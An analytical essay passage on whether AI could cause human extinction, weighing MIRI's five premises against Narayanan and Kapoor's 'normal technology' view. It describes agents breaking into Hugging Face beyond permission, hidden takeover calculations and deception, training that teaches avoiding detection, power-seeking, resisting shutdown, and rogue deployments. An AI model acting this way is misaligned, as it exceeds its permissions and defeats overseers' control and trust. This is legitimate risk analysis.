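5. People could not repair the first grave failure.

Other writers divide the argument differently. For example, AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* covers most of the last three premises with the single claim that superhuman systems with bad goals would be able to take control of the future from humans.

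The conclusion depends on all five premises. If someone gave each premise a 90% chance, assuming the earlier ones were true, the chance that all five hold would be about 59%. At 70% each, it would be about 17%. A critic can therefore undermine the argument by casting serious doubt on any one premise.

### Premise 1: AI will pursue long-range goals better than people

The leading AI companies say they want to build systems that can do anything a person can, and MIRI sees no reason for progress to stop there. Within a year, Go programs went from never having beaten a professional to never losing to the best. A later program, AlphaGo Zero, began with no strategy and no records of human games, and surpassed every human player in three days. Computers also have more room to grow than brains. Transistors can switch at least ten million times faster than neurons can fire. A company can also add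 chips to a computer, whereas the width of the birth canal limited the size of human brains.

A system can be clever without pursuing goals, but MIRI thinks that long tasks require both cleverness and the pursuit of goals. Large engineering projects run into obstacles that nobody planned for, and finishing them takes the skill to get around those obstacles and a disposition to keep going. A company that wants AI to do such work will therefore look for persistence, as OpenAI did when it trained the research model that took part in the Hugging Face break-in.

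In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor call AI "normal" in the sense that electricity and the internet are, meaning that it may transform society, but over decades and under human control. They think games give a misleading picture of progress. A program can learn chess in a few hours by playing against itself, because losing a game does no harm. Self-driving cars improved through a similar loop, as better driving brought in better data, but this took more than two decades because mistakes on the road are dangerous.

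They expect similar delays wherever errors have serious consequences. One of their examples is a tool that the company Epic built to predict sepsis in hospital patients. It looked accurate in the company's own tests, but one of the signals it used was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics. In real hospitals it missed two thirds of the cases.

Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that AI should be compared with people who use AI, not with unaided people, and they see few real tasks where AI alone would be far ahead. They predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained humans, especially teams, at forecasting political events or at persuading people to act against their own interests. They think that chance limits how well anyone can do such tasks, and that people already come close to that limit.

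The usual reply is that slow adoption is irrelevant. In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, oliviahelens grants that the effects may be gradual at first, but argues that this does not show that AI is continuous with earlier technologies. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) says his framework holds "unless/until there's a discontinuity". His newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, gives recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the development of better AI, as an example of such a discontinuity, though he is not very worried about it.

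Narayanan and Kapoor also concede, in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026), that an attacker can do harm without going through the slow process by which organisations adopt a technology. They are writing about human attackers, but the point applies equally to an AI system acting on its own. OpenAI's research model had no customers when it broke into Hugging Face. Slow adoption is therefore good evidence about jobs and economic growth, but much weaker evidence about what the most capable system in a laboratory could do.

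### Premise 2: present methods cannot reliably give AI good goals

The experiments with proxies, the CoinRun agent and the models trained on insecure code all support this premise to some degree. In Cold Takes' *Why Would AI "Aim" To Defeat Humanity?*, Karnofsky adds a reason to expect the problem to grow as models improve. He imagines a person who rewards a model for answers that seem honest and accurate. The model could learn either to tell the truth or to say whatever that person will believe.

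Suppose the judge asks 1,000 questions and is wrong about 20 of them. A model that always tells the truth gets 980 approvals, while one that always tells the judge what he believes gets 1,000. Training to maximise the score therefore favours the second model. Having a panel check some answers helps with one person's mistakes, but the training then rewards answers that convince the panel. Karnofsky assumes that the model is capable enough to learn how its judges think, so the argument applies more to future systems than present ones.

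Developers also can't simply check the finished model for bad goals. Großmann cites a 2026 proof by Ayushi Agarwal about testing whether a model satisfies an alignment requirement on every possible input. For a basic kind of neural network, this problem is NP-hard, meaning that no known method solves every case in a reasonable time as the network grows. For systems that can run any program, no method can solve every case. These are worst-case results, so people may still be able to check a particular system for a narrow requirement.

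The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell objected to the premise on different grounds in *We Shouldn't Be Scared by 'Superintelligent A.I.'*, a 2019 New York Times essay. Russell had imagined an AI system that is told to restore carbon dioxide to its preindustrial level and does so by getting rid of people. Mitchell doubted that a machine could be far more intelligent than people and still lack the common sense to see that nobody wanted this.

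Narayanan and Kapoor raise a more practical version of the objection. Suppose someone sends a robot to a shop to get some paperclips as quickly as possible, and it ignores traffic laws or tries to steal the paperclips. The owner would switch it off and have it redesigned long before anyone trusted it with an important decision.

The argument does not require a machine that misunderstands its instructions, though Mitchell's objection works well against that case. Nick Bostrom, in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), argued that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, which he called the orthogonality thesis. A system may know exactly what people meant and still pursue something else. The agents that attacked Hugging Face, for example, wrote that the attack was out of bounds and then carried on. MIRI agrees that disaster is unlikely to come from a badly worded wish,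 because it doubts that developers could get a system to pursue any particular wish.

The robot example is harder to answer. Testing removes systems that behave badly in tests, and most products improve this way. MIRI answers that testing changes behaviour without changing goals. A trainer can teach a tiger not to eat him, but this does not make the tiger care about the trainer's survival.

That may be true, yet the experiments do not show how often good behaviour hides a bad goal. Most of the misbehaviour in current models looks more like a set of habits than a settled aim. Karnofsky's conclusion also depends on the assumption that developers take no specific measures against the problem. He suggests some such measures in Cold Takes' *High-level hopes for AI alignment*, where he compares humanity to an eight-year-old who has to hire someone to run a company. The child could limit what the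 manager knows and is allowed to decide, or get the candidates to criticise one another. Developers might likewise restrict AI systems and use some of them to supervise others. MIRI, however, considers it unsound to rely on unaligned systems for work as complex as alignment research.

### Premise 3: most goals favour resources and survival

Steve Omohundro, a computer scientist, gave an early version of this premise in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008). He warned that unless its designers took care to prevent it, even a robot built to play chess might resist being turned off, break into other machines to copy itself, and acquire resources, because each of these could help it win more games. In 2012 Bostrom generalised the point as instrumental convergence, the idea that very different final goals share many of the same useful means, including survival, resources and keeping the goal itself unchanged.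 Russell illustrates the need for survival with a robot told to fetch coffee, which it can't do if it has been switched off.

As a toy example, suppose an AI system could bring about five possible outcomes, one by being switched off and four by staying on. If its goal is equally likely to favour any of the five, staying on is the better choice four times out of five. The system can make this choice without fearing death, because it needs only a goal and the ability to compare its options.

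MIRI describes how such a system could kill people without hostility. It might use the land, energy or materials that people need. It might remove humans because they could build a rival AI with different goals. Or it might expand its industry until the waste heat made the Earth uninhabitable. Karnofsky makes the more general point that controlling the whole world makes almost any aim easier to achieve. Ordinary people with ambitious aims don't try to take control, partly because they would fail and partly because most of them think it would be wrong.

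Several philosophers think the premise supports less than it seems to. In *Instrumental Divergence* (2024), J. Dmitri Gallow used decision theory to examine agents with randomly chosen desires. He found that they would lean towards keeping their desires unchanged and towards options that leave more choices open later. He found no similar leaning towards the other items on Bostrom's list, and concluded that the result only weakly supports the prediction of catastrophe. Thorstad objects that a system with slightly wrong values would not necessarily disempower humanity. Sienicki and Sienicki accept that resources and continued operation could be useful to a system, but deny that every capable AI must therefore seek power or resist intervention.

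These objections apply to the toy example, which counted the possible goals as equally likely, even though developers do not pick goals at random. If training gave a system the goal of doing a task and stopping when told, the other four outcomes would not matter. Obtaining resources also takes effort and can be risky. A system whose goal is one cup of coffee has no use for a second power station, and fighting its owner would put the coffee at risk.

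Karnofsky replies that companies will want AI not just to fetch coffee but to run businesses that beat competitors who also use AI, and he expects such open-ended tasks to produce open-ended aims. He admits that he finds this part of his case less convincing than the rest, and that more detailed discussions of the problem tend to be inconclusive. Instrumental convergence is therefore a good reason to watch for power-seeking, especially in systems with ambitious, long-term tasks, but it does not make power-seeking inevitable.

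Another objection, from economics, is that an AI system might find it worthwhile to keep people around, because David Ricardo showed that two parties can both gain from trade even when one is better at producing everything. MIRI answers that the argument fails when one side gains more by taking than by trading, just as people did not go on trading with horses after the car was invented.

### Premise 4: AI could prevail over human resistance

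Russell compares the world to a larger chessboard, on which machines may one day be "making better moves than you". MIRI asks readers to picture, as a minimum, a small nation of brilliant scientists who never rest and think 10,000 times faster than normal people. In one week they would do almost 200 years of thinking. MIRI expects them to defeat humanity for the same reason a modern army would defeat one from the 11th century.

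MIRI acknowledges that faster thinking does not speed up everything. Suppose a new technology normally takes ten years, eight for thinking and two for physical tests. If the thinking were 10,000 times faster, it would take about seven hours, but the tests would still take two years, so the whole project would be only about five times faster. MIRI replies that a fast thinker would rely more on planning and simulation, as the designers of space probes do, and would favour very small machines or engineered microorganisms, which allow quicker experiments. Whether this would shorten the tests enough depends on biology and engineering, and nobody can settle it by reasoning alone.

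The chess comparison also leaves out the difference in starting resources. Chess players start with the same pieces, whereas people start with nearly all the factories, weapons and power stations. A club player can beat an excellent program that begins without its queen and rooks. Sienicki and Sienicki therefore treat intelligence, resources and coordination as separate requirements.

In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, published on Cold Takes, Karnofsky argues that AI could defeat humanity without being cleverer than people. Training a model takes far more computing power than running it. Suppose, with invented figures, that a company trains a model on 100,000 chips and that each chip can then run ten copies. The company can run a million copies as soon as training ends. Using a report by Ajeya Cotra, Karnofsky calculates that the computing power needed to train the first human-level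 AI could run several hundred million copies for about a year. That would be more than 100 times the personnel of the US armed forces, and 5% to 10% of the world's working-age population. The copies could then earn money to rent more computers.

Karnofsky thinks AI systems' lack of bodies would offer people little protection. He asks readers to imagine a huge and growing population of skilled people on another planet trying to bring down civilisation over the internet. They could recruit human allies, make money and operate machines remotely. He also doesn't expect different AI systems to keep one another in check if their goals all differ from human goals, because they might find it easier to make deals with each other than with people. The evidence from the Hugging Face agents is mixed, because they joined forces readily but coordinated poorly.

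Narayanan and Kapoor object to the step from capability to power, because a system that can do almost anything may still have permission to do very little. They would give each system only the access its task requires, keep its actions reversible where possible, monitor it and stop it automatically if it crosses a set limit. They leave military AI out of their analysis, which is an important gap. They also grant that a single AI agent controlling almost every consumer device might cause a catastrophic loss of data, although they consider that concentration of power the bigger problem.

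AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes that such controls are enough without alignment. MIRI adds that a superintelligence with no access to the world would be useless, so its owners will be tempted to give it access. The Hugging Face break-in supports each side in part. OpenAI's agents gained access that nobody had granted, but OpenAI had also neglected several of the precautions that Narayanan and Kapoor recommend. The break-in provides little evidence about how well careful controls would work against a much more capable system.

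### Premise 5: people could not repair the first grave failure

Engineers usually learn from failure. Yudkowsky and Soares think they could not do this with superintelligence, because the methods that worked on weaker systems would have to work the first time on one that could kill everybody. MIRI compares the problem to choosing someone for a powerful office. Giving a candidate power in a board game, while he knows that people are watching, would not show whether he would abuse real power.

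Suppose a system values the outcome of a successful takeover at 100, the outcome of a failed open attempt at 0, and the results it can expect under human control at 40. If its chance of winning is p, an attempt is worth 100 × p on average, which exceeds 40 only when p is above 40%. At a 5% chance, the system cooperates. A tester who sees it cooperate cannot tell it apart from a system that accepts human control for its own sake, but only the first system would attempt a takeover if the chance rose to 60%.

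Attempts to correct bad behaviour might make this worse. Karnofsky describes a scenario in which developers catch early systems deceiving people and train them not to. The systems instead learn "Never engage in deception that might get noticed." Later, a few systems embezzle money, the developers train against that too, and accidents become rarer. Most people conclude that AI is becoming safer, although the systems may only be getting better at avoiding detection.

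He does expect warnings, including some failed attempts to take over. Systems that misjudge their chances would reveal themselves too early, and people could learn from them. A commenter on the LessWrong version of MIRI's text made a similar point by asking whether its conclusion would change if researchers had three years to work on AI near human level before it became obviously superintelligent. MIRI doubts that time alone would help. A cautious project may stop when it sees danger, but less cautious ones may continue, and governments may hesitate to shut down AI that their economies depend on.

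Narayanan and Kapoor treat deception as an engineering problem. Better AI makes deception both easier to carry out and easier to detect, and developers have the advantage of being able to examine a system from the inside. How much this helps depends on how well they understand what they find.

Sienicki and Sienicki question the last step, from a grave failure to a permanent one. Even an unprecedented global disaster would not necessarily kill everyone, because people live in many places and conditions, and some would probably adapt. Anyone who argues for extinction has to explain why intervention, survival and recovery would all fail. Those who expect disaster answer that, unlike an earthquake, a hostile or indifferent AI would still be there to interfere with recovery. But this answer depends on premises 3 and 4. If either is weak, premise 5 is much weaker than it first appears.

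### What each side takes from ordinary software

The history of software enters the argument on both sides, though not equally at every step.

| Premise | MIRI, Yudkowsky and Soares | Narayanan and Kapoor |
|---|---|---|
| 1. AI pursues long-range goals better than people | Support: game programs quickly overtook the best players | Evidence against rapid change: self-driving cars took more than two decades |
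| 2. Nobody can reliably give it good goals | Little evidence, because people write the rules of ordinary programs | Evidence against danger: agents like the boat racer would be ineffective more than dangerous |
| 3. Most goals favour resources and survival | Support: a chess program captures pieces because this helps it win | No software precedent either way |
| 4. AI could prevail | Little evidence, because ordinary software is not an intelligent opponent | Evidence against: defenders benefited from superhuman bug-finding tools |
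| 5. The first failure is beyond repair | Support: engineers cannot retrieve a space probe to fix it | Evidence against: worms led people to build better defences |

Bug-finding tools are the most interesting precedent. A fuzzer, for instance, feeds a program huge numbers of unusual inputs to see whether it crashes. Kapoor and Narayanan point out that such tools have long found weaknesses on a scale no person could match, and that anyone could download them for free. Attackers had them too, but defenders knew their own systems better and could use the tools more effectively. The response to early internet worms was similar. People paid for reports of weaknesses, improved operating systems and tested programs automatically, rather than restricting access to computers. The change was painful, and for a time 15-year-olds could bring down leading websites.

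The defeat of worms like Morris's is relevant to AI even though the worms followed fixed instructions. The people who write malicious software change their methods, and defenders have coped with them for decades. This record is evidence against the idea that any powerful new means of attack must overwhelm society. It does not cover the case in premise 4, where the attacker would be better than the defenders at almost everything and could copy itself.

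Yudkowsky and Soares compare aligning a superintelligence with building space probes, nuclear reactors and secure computer systems. A fault in a probe may be out of reach, a fault in a reactor may develop too fast to correct, and a deliberate attacker may exploit a fault in a computer system. The loss of Mars Polar Lander fits the comparison well, because nobody could correct its software after it had shut off the engines. But NASA could build another lander, so the case shows only that a first failure can be final for one machine. The argument needs its other premises to show that a first failure with a superintelligence would be final for humanity.

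### A harmful whole made of well-behaved parts

Large-scale harm may not require an AI that seeks power or disobeys anyone. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Jan Kulveit and colleagues (2025) argue that people could lose control of civilisation through many small decisions to hand work over to AI. Economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because they need people as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and audiences. If AI takes over these roles, the institutions have less reason to respond to human needs.

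A government that collects most of its revenue from taxes on wages has a strong interest in keeping its citizens healthy, educated and willing to work. If most of the revenue came from companies run by AI, that interest would weaken, even if elections continued. The companies could also use their wealth to influence elections and the news. Kulveit and colleagues expect changes in the economy, politics and culture to reinforce one another in this way. This could happen even if every AI system involved did exactly what its owner asked.

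Großmann gives a more general reason why this is possible, which is that a system can be unaligned even when each of its parts is aligned. His clearest example is a study of predictive policing by Danielle Ensign and others. Suppose two districts have the same amount of crime, but past records show 11 crimes in one and 10 in the other. A program sends each day's patrol to the district with more recorded crime. The officers record another crime there, so the figures become 12 and 10, and the next patrol goes to the same district. The police correctly record every crime they see, and the program does what its designers asked, yet one district gets all the patrols.

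Großmann finds a similar problem in groups of AI agents. Shen and others built organisations out of models trained to follow Anthropic's published principles for Claude. The organisations met business goals better than single agents did, but their solutions followed the ethical principles less closely. Großmann is careful about such results, because none of the studies he cites shows that the agents were perfectly aligned to begin with. The studies show that safety training for individual models does not guarantee good behaviour in a group, but they do not show that well-aligned agents behave badly together.

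AI can also cause harm by making a harmless action easier. A citizen who uses AI to write an objection to a planning application does nothing wrong. But if hundreds of thousands do so, the office that must read the objections may stop functioning, because it relied on the effort of writing them to limit their number. Narayanan and Kapoor would say that people and institutions will adjust. Großmann agrees that institutions mediate AI's effects, but points out that they also adapt to new incentives, in ways that can create new risks.

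The two camps are closer here than on any of the five premises. Narayanan and Kapoor worry a good deal about inequality, concentrated power and the decline of democracy. They think these dangers matter more than a takeover if AI is normal technology, but doubt that they would end civilisation. Sienicki and Sienicki argue that handing decisions to AI does not by itself disempower humanity, because people may keep the right to decide and the means to replace the systems. Losing that control would meet their definition of an existential catastrophe only if people had no realistic way to regain it.

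A slow loss of this kind gives people more time to respond than a sudden attack, but perhaps less to prompt a response. Nothing alerts people when a government comes to depend a little less on its citizens, and each step may benefit whoever takes it. Kulveit and colleagues describe a plausible way this could happen, but that is not evidence that voters, courts and owners would all fail to reverse it.

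The writers also disagree about remedies. MIRI wants a halt until someone has solved the alignment problem, whereas Großmann thinks even a solution would leave the risks that arise between systems. Narayanan and Kapoor warn that keeping powerful AI in a few closely guarded places might help contain a superintelligence but would concentrate power in the hands of whoever guards it.

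## Whether such a disaster is near: trends, estimates and disagreement

Someone could accept all five premises and still expect the disaster to be a century away, so calling it "looming" requires separate evidence that it is close. Because nobody can measure how far off an unprecedented catastrophe is, researchers track how quickly AI is gaining the abilities that the argument depends on, or ask experts how likely they think the disaster is.

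Bengio and colleagues think that between now and 2030 AI progress could plausibly slow, continue at recent rates or accelerate dramatically, for instance if AI begins to speed up AI research. They describe an "evidence dilemma" for governments, who can entrench measures that do not work if they act too early, but can leave people exposed to serious harm if they wait for conclusive data.

### How long a task AI can complete

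The most widely used measure of progress is METR's time horizon. METR records how long skilled people take to complete a set of tasks, mostly in software. AI agents then attempt the same tasks, and they generally succeed less often as the tasks get longer. METR fits a curve to the results to find the task length at which an agent would succeed half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* also gives the length for 80% success. If a model completes 90% of one-hour tasks, 50% of eight-hour tasks and 15% of 40-hour tasks, its 50% time horizon is eight hours. The eight hours are the time a skilled person takes, and the model might finish the same task in ten minutes.

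In March 2025, the best public models had a horizon of about an hour. In November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and a doubling time of about 3.6 months. If that trend continued, the horizon would grow tenfold in a year, to about 270 hours, or nearly seven working weeks, by November 2027.

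The trend in time horizons is more reliable than the horizons themselves. METR treats its human completion times as exact, although some rest on only a few attempts. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, allowed for this uncertainty and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if METR's human testers were unusually fast or slow. A horizon of 27 hours could then be anywhere from about 12 to 62 hours.

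The measure is also a poor guide to other kinds of work. METR (2026) found horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that involve looking at a computer screen, and estimated Claude 4.5 Sonnet's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR also asked models to design new tests of AI, a task that requires judgement, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. But the newest models reached "borderline above the bar" on this kind of task, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier.

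Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, thinks benchmarks give a badly distorted picture. He compares them with figures that OpenAI and Google have released on the work their own staff give to AI. He calculates that, at 80% success, estimates based on METR's measure are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. This implies that OpenAI's models could reliably handle only about 12 minutes of real work, and Google's about nine. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reached a similar result on a smaller scale. She tried six models on real tasks from her employer, the research group Epoch AI, and none met its standard for an employee.

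This is strong evidence against reading the time horizon as a forecast of when AI will replace workers. It gives less reason to think a disaster is far off, because an employer needs an assistant that is right nearly every time, while an agent trying to break into a computer system can fail many times and still get in.

### Whether AI is speeding up its own development

If AI substantially sped up AI research, forecasts based on past progress would underestimate future progress. In an October 2026 securities filing reported by Infobae, Anthropic said that Claude wrote over 90% of the company's code contributions in September, and that each engineer contributed more than 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter as in 2024. In a September post, Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of its research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February, although that estimate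 relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models.

An increase in code output can overstate the increase in research progress. If a researcher spends half her time coding and the rest of her work cannot go any faster, even instant coding would only double what she gets done. Thomas Kwa of METR used similar reasoning to estimate what Anthropic's code figures imply about the speed of its research, though some of his colleagues disagree with his conclusion. When code output rises 45-fold, either AI is also speeding up much of the other work, or a lot of the code has little value.

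METR has looked at Anthropic's internal data more directly. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports METR's findings that the company's models have improved about twice as fast since October 2025 as before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI is probably responsible for most of the acceleration. Outsiders cannot check much of this. METR writes in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, because Anthropic said it could help other developers. METR adds that much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations.

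Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not see the removed evidence, argues that a doubling is a bigger change than it sounds. Models improve through better methods and more computing power. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) estimates that if only the methods are improving faster, they must improve two to three times as fast for overall progress to double. Finding better methods takes both labour and experiments. In her simple model the two matter equally, so progress on methods rises with the square root of labour when the computing power for experiments stays the same. Doubling the pace of that progress then takes four times the labour, and tripling it takes nine times.

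She puts the present figure at about ten, because easy discoveries run out, and notes that Anthropic's staff informally report about 12. Such reports are weak evidence. When Anthropic relied on a staff survey in its February 2026 risk report, METR (2026) objected to the small sample and the framing of the questions, and said that people struggle to judge their own speed-up accurately.

METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) reports a smaller but firmer number from a pilot experiment. METR randomly assigned people to work with either Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6 and gave them eight hours to make a program for training models run faster. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. The pilot covered only one task, and it compared two models with each other rather than work with and without AI.

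Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) reported in October that Google DeepMind had found no significant speed-up in AI progress. The company's internal index of capability had risen at a steady rate, even though AI wrote most of its production code. People still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. DeepMind's new model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored unusually well, which the company attributed to more computing power and organisational investment.

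A month later, however, Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior leader at DeepMind, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the laboratory's recent gains, The News International reported on 29 November. His interview remark is weaker evidence than an index, but it makes DeepMind a less convincing counterexample. The two companies may also measure progress differently, or Anthropic may be further ahead. Epoch AI found faster progress on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, and cautions that the speed-up may not extend to other areas.

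Even if AI speeds up AI research, progress could level off or keep accelerating, depending on how much each round of improvement adds. If the first round adds 10 points of capability and each later round adds 80% as much as the one before, the total never exceeds 50 points. If each adds 120% as much, the total grows without limit. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, now expects AI to automate AI research much sooner than he did before, but is only moderately more inclined to expect an explosion afterwards. Experiments need computing power, and a shortage could still slow progress later. Mowshowitz is more alarmed, and writes that a naive extrapolation puts full self-improvement less than a year away, though he accepts that the estimates could be wrong or that bottlenecks could appear.

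### Whether agents could already escape control

On the narrower question of whether today's agents could start operating outside their developers' control, METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* concluded that agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could plausibly start small "rogue deployments". A rogue deployment is a set of agents that run on their own without human knowledge or permission. METR thought the agents could not make these deployments highly robust against people trying to find and stop them.

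The Hugging Face break-in that July fits this description quite well, because the agents spent more than two days in the company's systems without permission before Hugging Face shut them out. METR expected such deployments to become substantially harder to stop in the months after its assessment. A disaster of the kind MIRI predicts would require a deployment that nobody could stop.

### What AI researchers have told surveys

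The best-known survey of AI researchers is *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Katja Grace and colleagues (2024). In late 2023 they contacted people who had published at leading AI conferences, and 2,778 replied, a response rate of about 15%. Some respondents estimated the chance that future advances in AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", and their median answer was 5%.

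| Year of survey | Replies | Response rate | Outcome | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 21% | An "extremely bad" long-run result of human-level AI, such as extinction | 5% |
| 2022 | 738 | 17% | Extinction or severe, permanent disempowerment | 5% |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | Extinction or severe, permanent disempowerment | 5% |

The steady 5% is less reliable than it looks. In 2023 a different group of respondents estimated the chance of the same outcome resulting specifically from people's inability to control AI, and their median was 10%. The two medians cannot both be right, because losing control is only one way AI might cause the outcome, and its probability cannot exceed the total.

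Wording also affected the dates. The researchers gave even odds that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047, but even odds that all occupations would be fully automated only by 2116, although the two outcomes are almost the same. The 2047 date was 13 years earlier than the one in the 2022 survey. All three surveys came before the agents that broke into Hugging Face, so they now mainly show what researchers used to expect.

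Someone can know how to build AI without being an expert on this risk. Severin Field surveyed 111 AI experts for *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), and only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, the idea behind premise 3.

*Forecasting Existential Risks* (2023), by Ezra Karger and colleagues, describes a tournament in which experts and "superforecasters", people with a good record in forecasting, spent months trying to persuade each other. By the end, the median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. Both groups underestimated AI progress. On average, the experts had given an 8.6% chance, and the superforecasters 2.3%, that AI would reach the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which it did that July. This is a reason to doubt the superforecasters'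 dates for AI progress, but a follow-up study found no link between accuracy on such near-term questions and beliefs about extinction.

### Multiplying the steps

Joe Carlsmith tried to make the estimate less of a guess by breaking it into steps. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), he gave each step a probability on the assumption that the earlier ones had happened, then multiplied them:

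| Step, by 2070 | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| People can build AI that plans and acts strategically | 65% | 65% |
| They have strong incentives to build it | 80% | 52% |
| Safe versions are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive | 40% | 21% |
| Some unsafe systems seek power and do enormous damage | 65% | 14% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
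| The result is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

The method shows where people disagree, but small errors in the steps can compound into a large one. Adding ten percentage points to the probability of each step, with the last capped at 100%, raises the result to 12.7%, while subtracting ten from each lowers it to 1.6%. Carlsmith later raised his own total to more than 10%.

Nate Soares of MIRI, reviewing the paper, objected that dividing a prediction into many stages tends to make it look unlikely, because people give each stage a moderate probability and forget how much they should change their minds if the earlier stages came true. Suppose someone would be 90% sure of each of the next two stages after seeing the first three happen. If she writes down 65% and 40% instead, her total falls from 16% to 5%. Soares's own numbers came to about 77%.

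The opposite error is just as possible, since someone who already expects disaster can find a high number for every step. The method did not bring careful readers closer together. David Thorstad, the philosopher who doubts that slightly wrong values would lead to catastrophe, also reviewed the paper and put the risk at less than one in a million.

### Personal estimates, and why nobody can check them

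People often call such a number their "p(doom)", short for "probability of doom". The personal estimates differ almost as much as the reviewers' totals. In September 2026, Evan Hubinger put the risk at more than 10% within ten years. MIRI's leaders put it at over 90% if governments do not intervene. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said in 2025 that there was a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly". Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award for computing with Hinton and Bengio, has put the risk below 0.01%.

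These are estimates of different things. Hubinger's covers extinction within a decade, and MIRI's depends on what governments do. Amodei's phrase could include disasters that people survive. Even people estimating the same thing disagree about the premises, and someone who doubts that AI would seek power will give a low number however fast AI improves.

Estimates also depend on how the question is asked. Karger and colleagues found that members of the public put the chance of human extinction at a few per cent when they answered in percentages. When the researchers offered odds, with examples of other rare events, the median estimate fell below one in a million.

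Narayanan and Kapoor concluded in a 2024 essay that governments should not base policy on such probabilities. Astronomers can estimate the risk from asteroids because they have records of past impacts and a good theory of how asteroids move. Forecasters of AI catastrophe have no past cases and no comparable theory, so their estimates are little more than personal judgement.

Waiting would not quickly show which forecasts are right. Suppose two forecasters seem equally credible today, and one gives a 10% chance of disaster in the next ten years while the other gives 1%. The first therefore gives a 90% chance of a safe decade, and the second gives 99%. If the decade passes safely, the odds shift from even to only 52 to 48 in favour of the second forecaster. If the disaster happens, they shift to ten to one in favour of the first, but by then it is too late for anyone to use that information.

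An estimate that can't be checked still has some use, because it shows others what a person believes and lets them hold that person to it. Hubinger's 10% is good evidence that someone who knows Anthropic's models well is worried, but it does little to establish that the true chance is 10% rather than 1% or 40%.

### Whether this worry displaces present harms

Some critics think the attention itself does harm. The AI ethics researcher Timnit Gebru and the linguist Emily Bender have argued since at least 2023 that speculation about powerful future machines distracts from what companies are doing now, such as exploiting workers, taking other people's data and concentrating power. In *主張：「超知能」近づく？*, an opinion piece in the Japanese edition of MIT Technology Review, Gebru and Bender (2026) say that talk of a "rogue" model shifts blame from the company to its product, and that the hacking incident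 was essentially a security failure.

That is partly right about Hugging Face, since OpenAI ignored alarms and left its test poorly isolated. There is also some evidence that attention to advanced AI displaces other concerns in the research on risk. The first *International AI Safety Report*, in 2025, covered bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects. Bengio and colleagues dropped these from the 2026 edition to concentrate on risks from the most advanced systems, leaving broader concerns to other assessments, such as one by a United Nations panel.

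The public does not seem to make the same trade. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested this with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain for *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). Reading headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about bias, misinformation or lost jobs, which concerned them more than catastrophe throughout. However, the experiments did not measure money or political attention, which are harder to divide between two issues than worry is.

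Some measures address the concerns of both sides. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* describes METR's proposal that companies keep a record of cases in which agents act against their users' wishes. Independent researchers would lead or review investigations of the worst cases, examining the company's training and safeguards as well as the model's behaviour. They could then establish how far the company was at fault for a break-in, which Gebru and Bender say the word "rogue" conceals.
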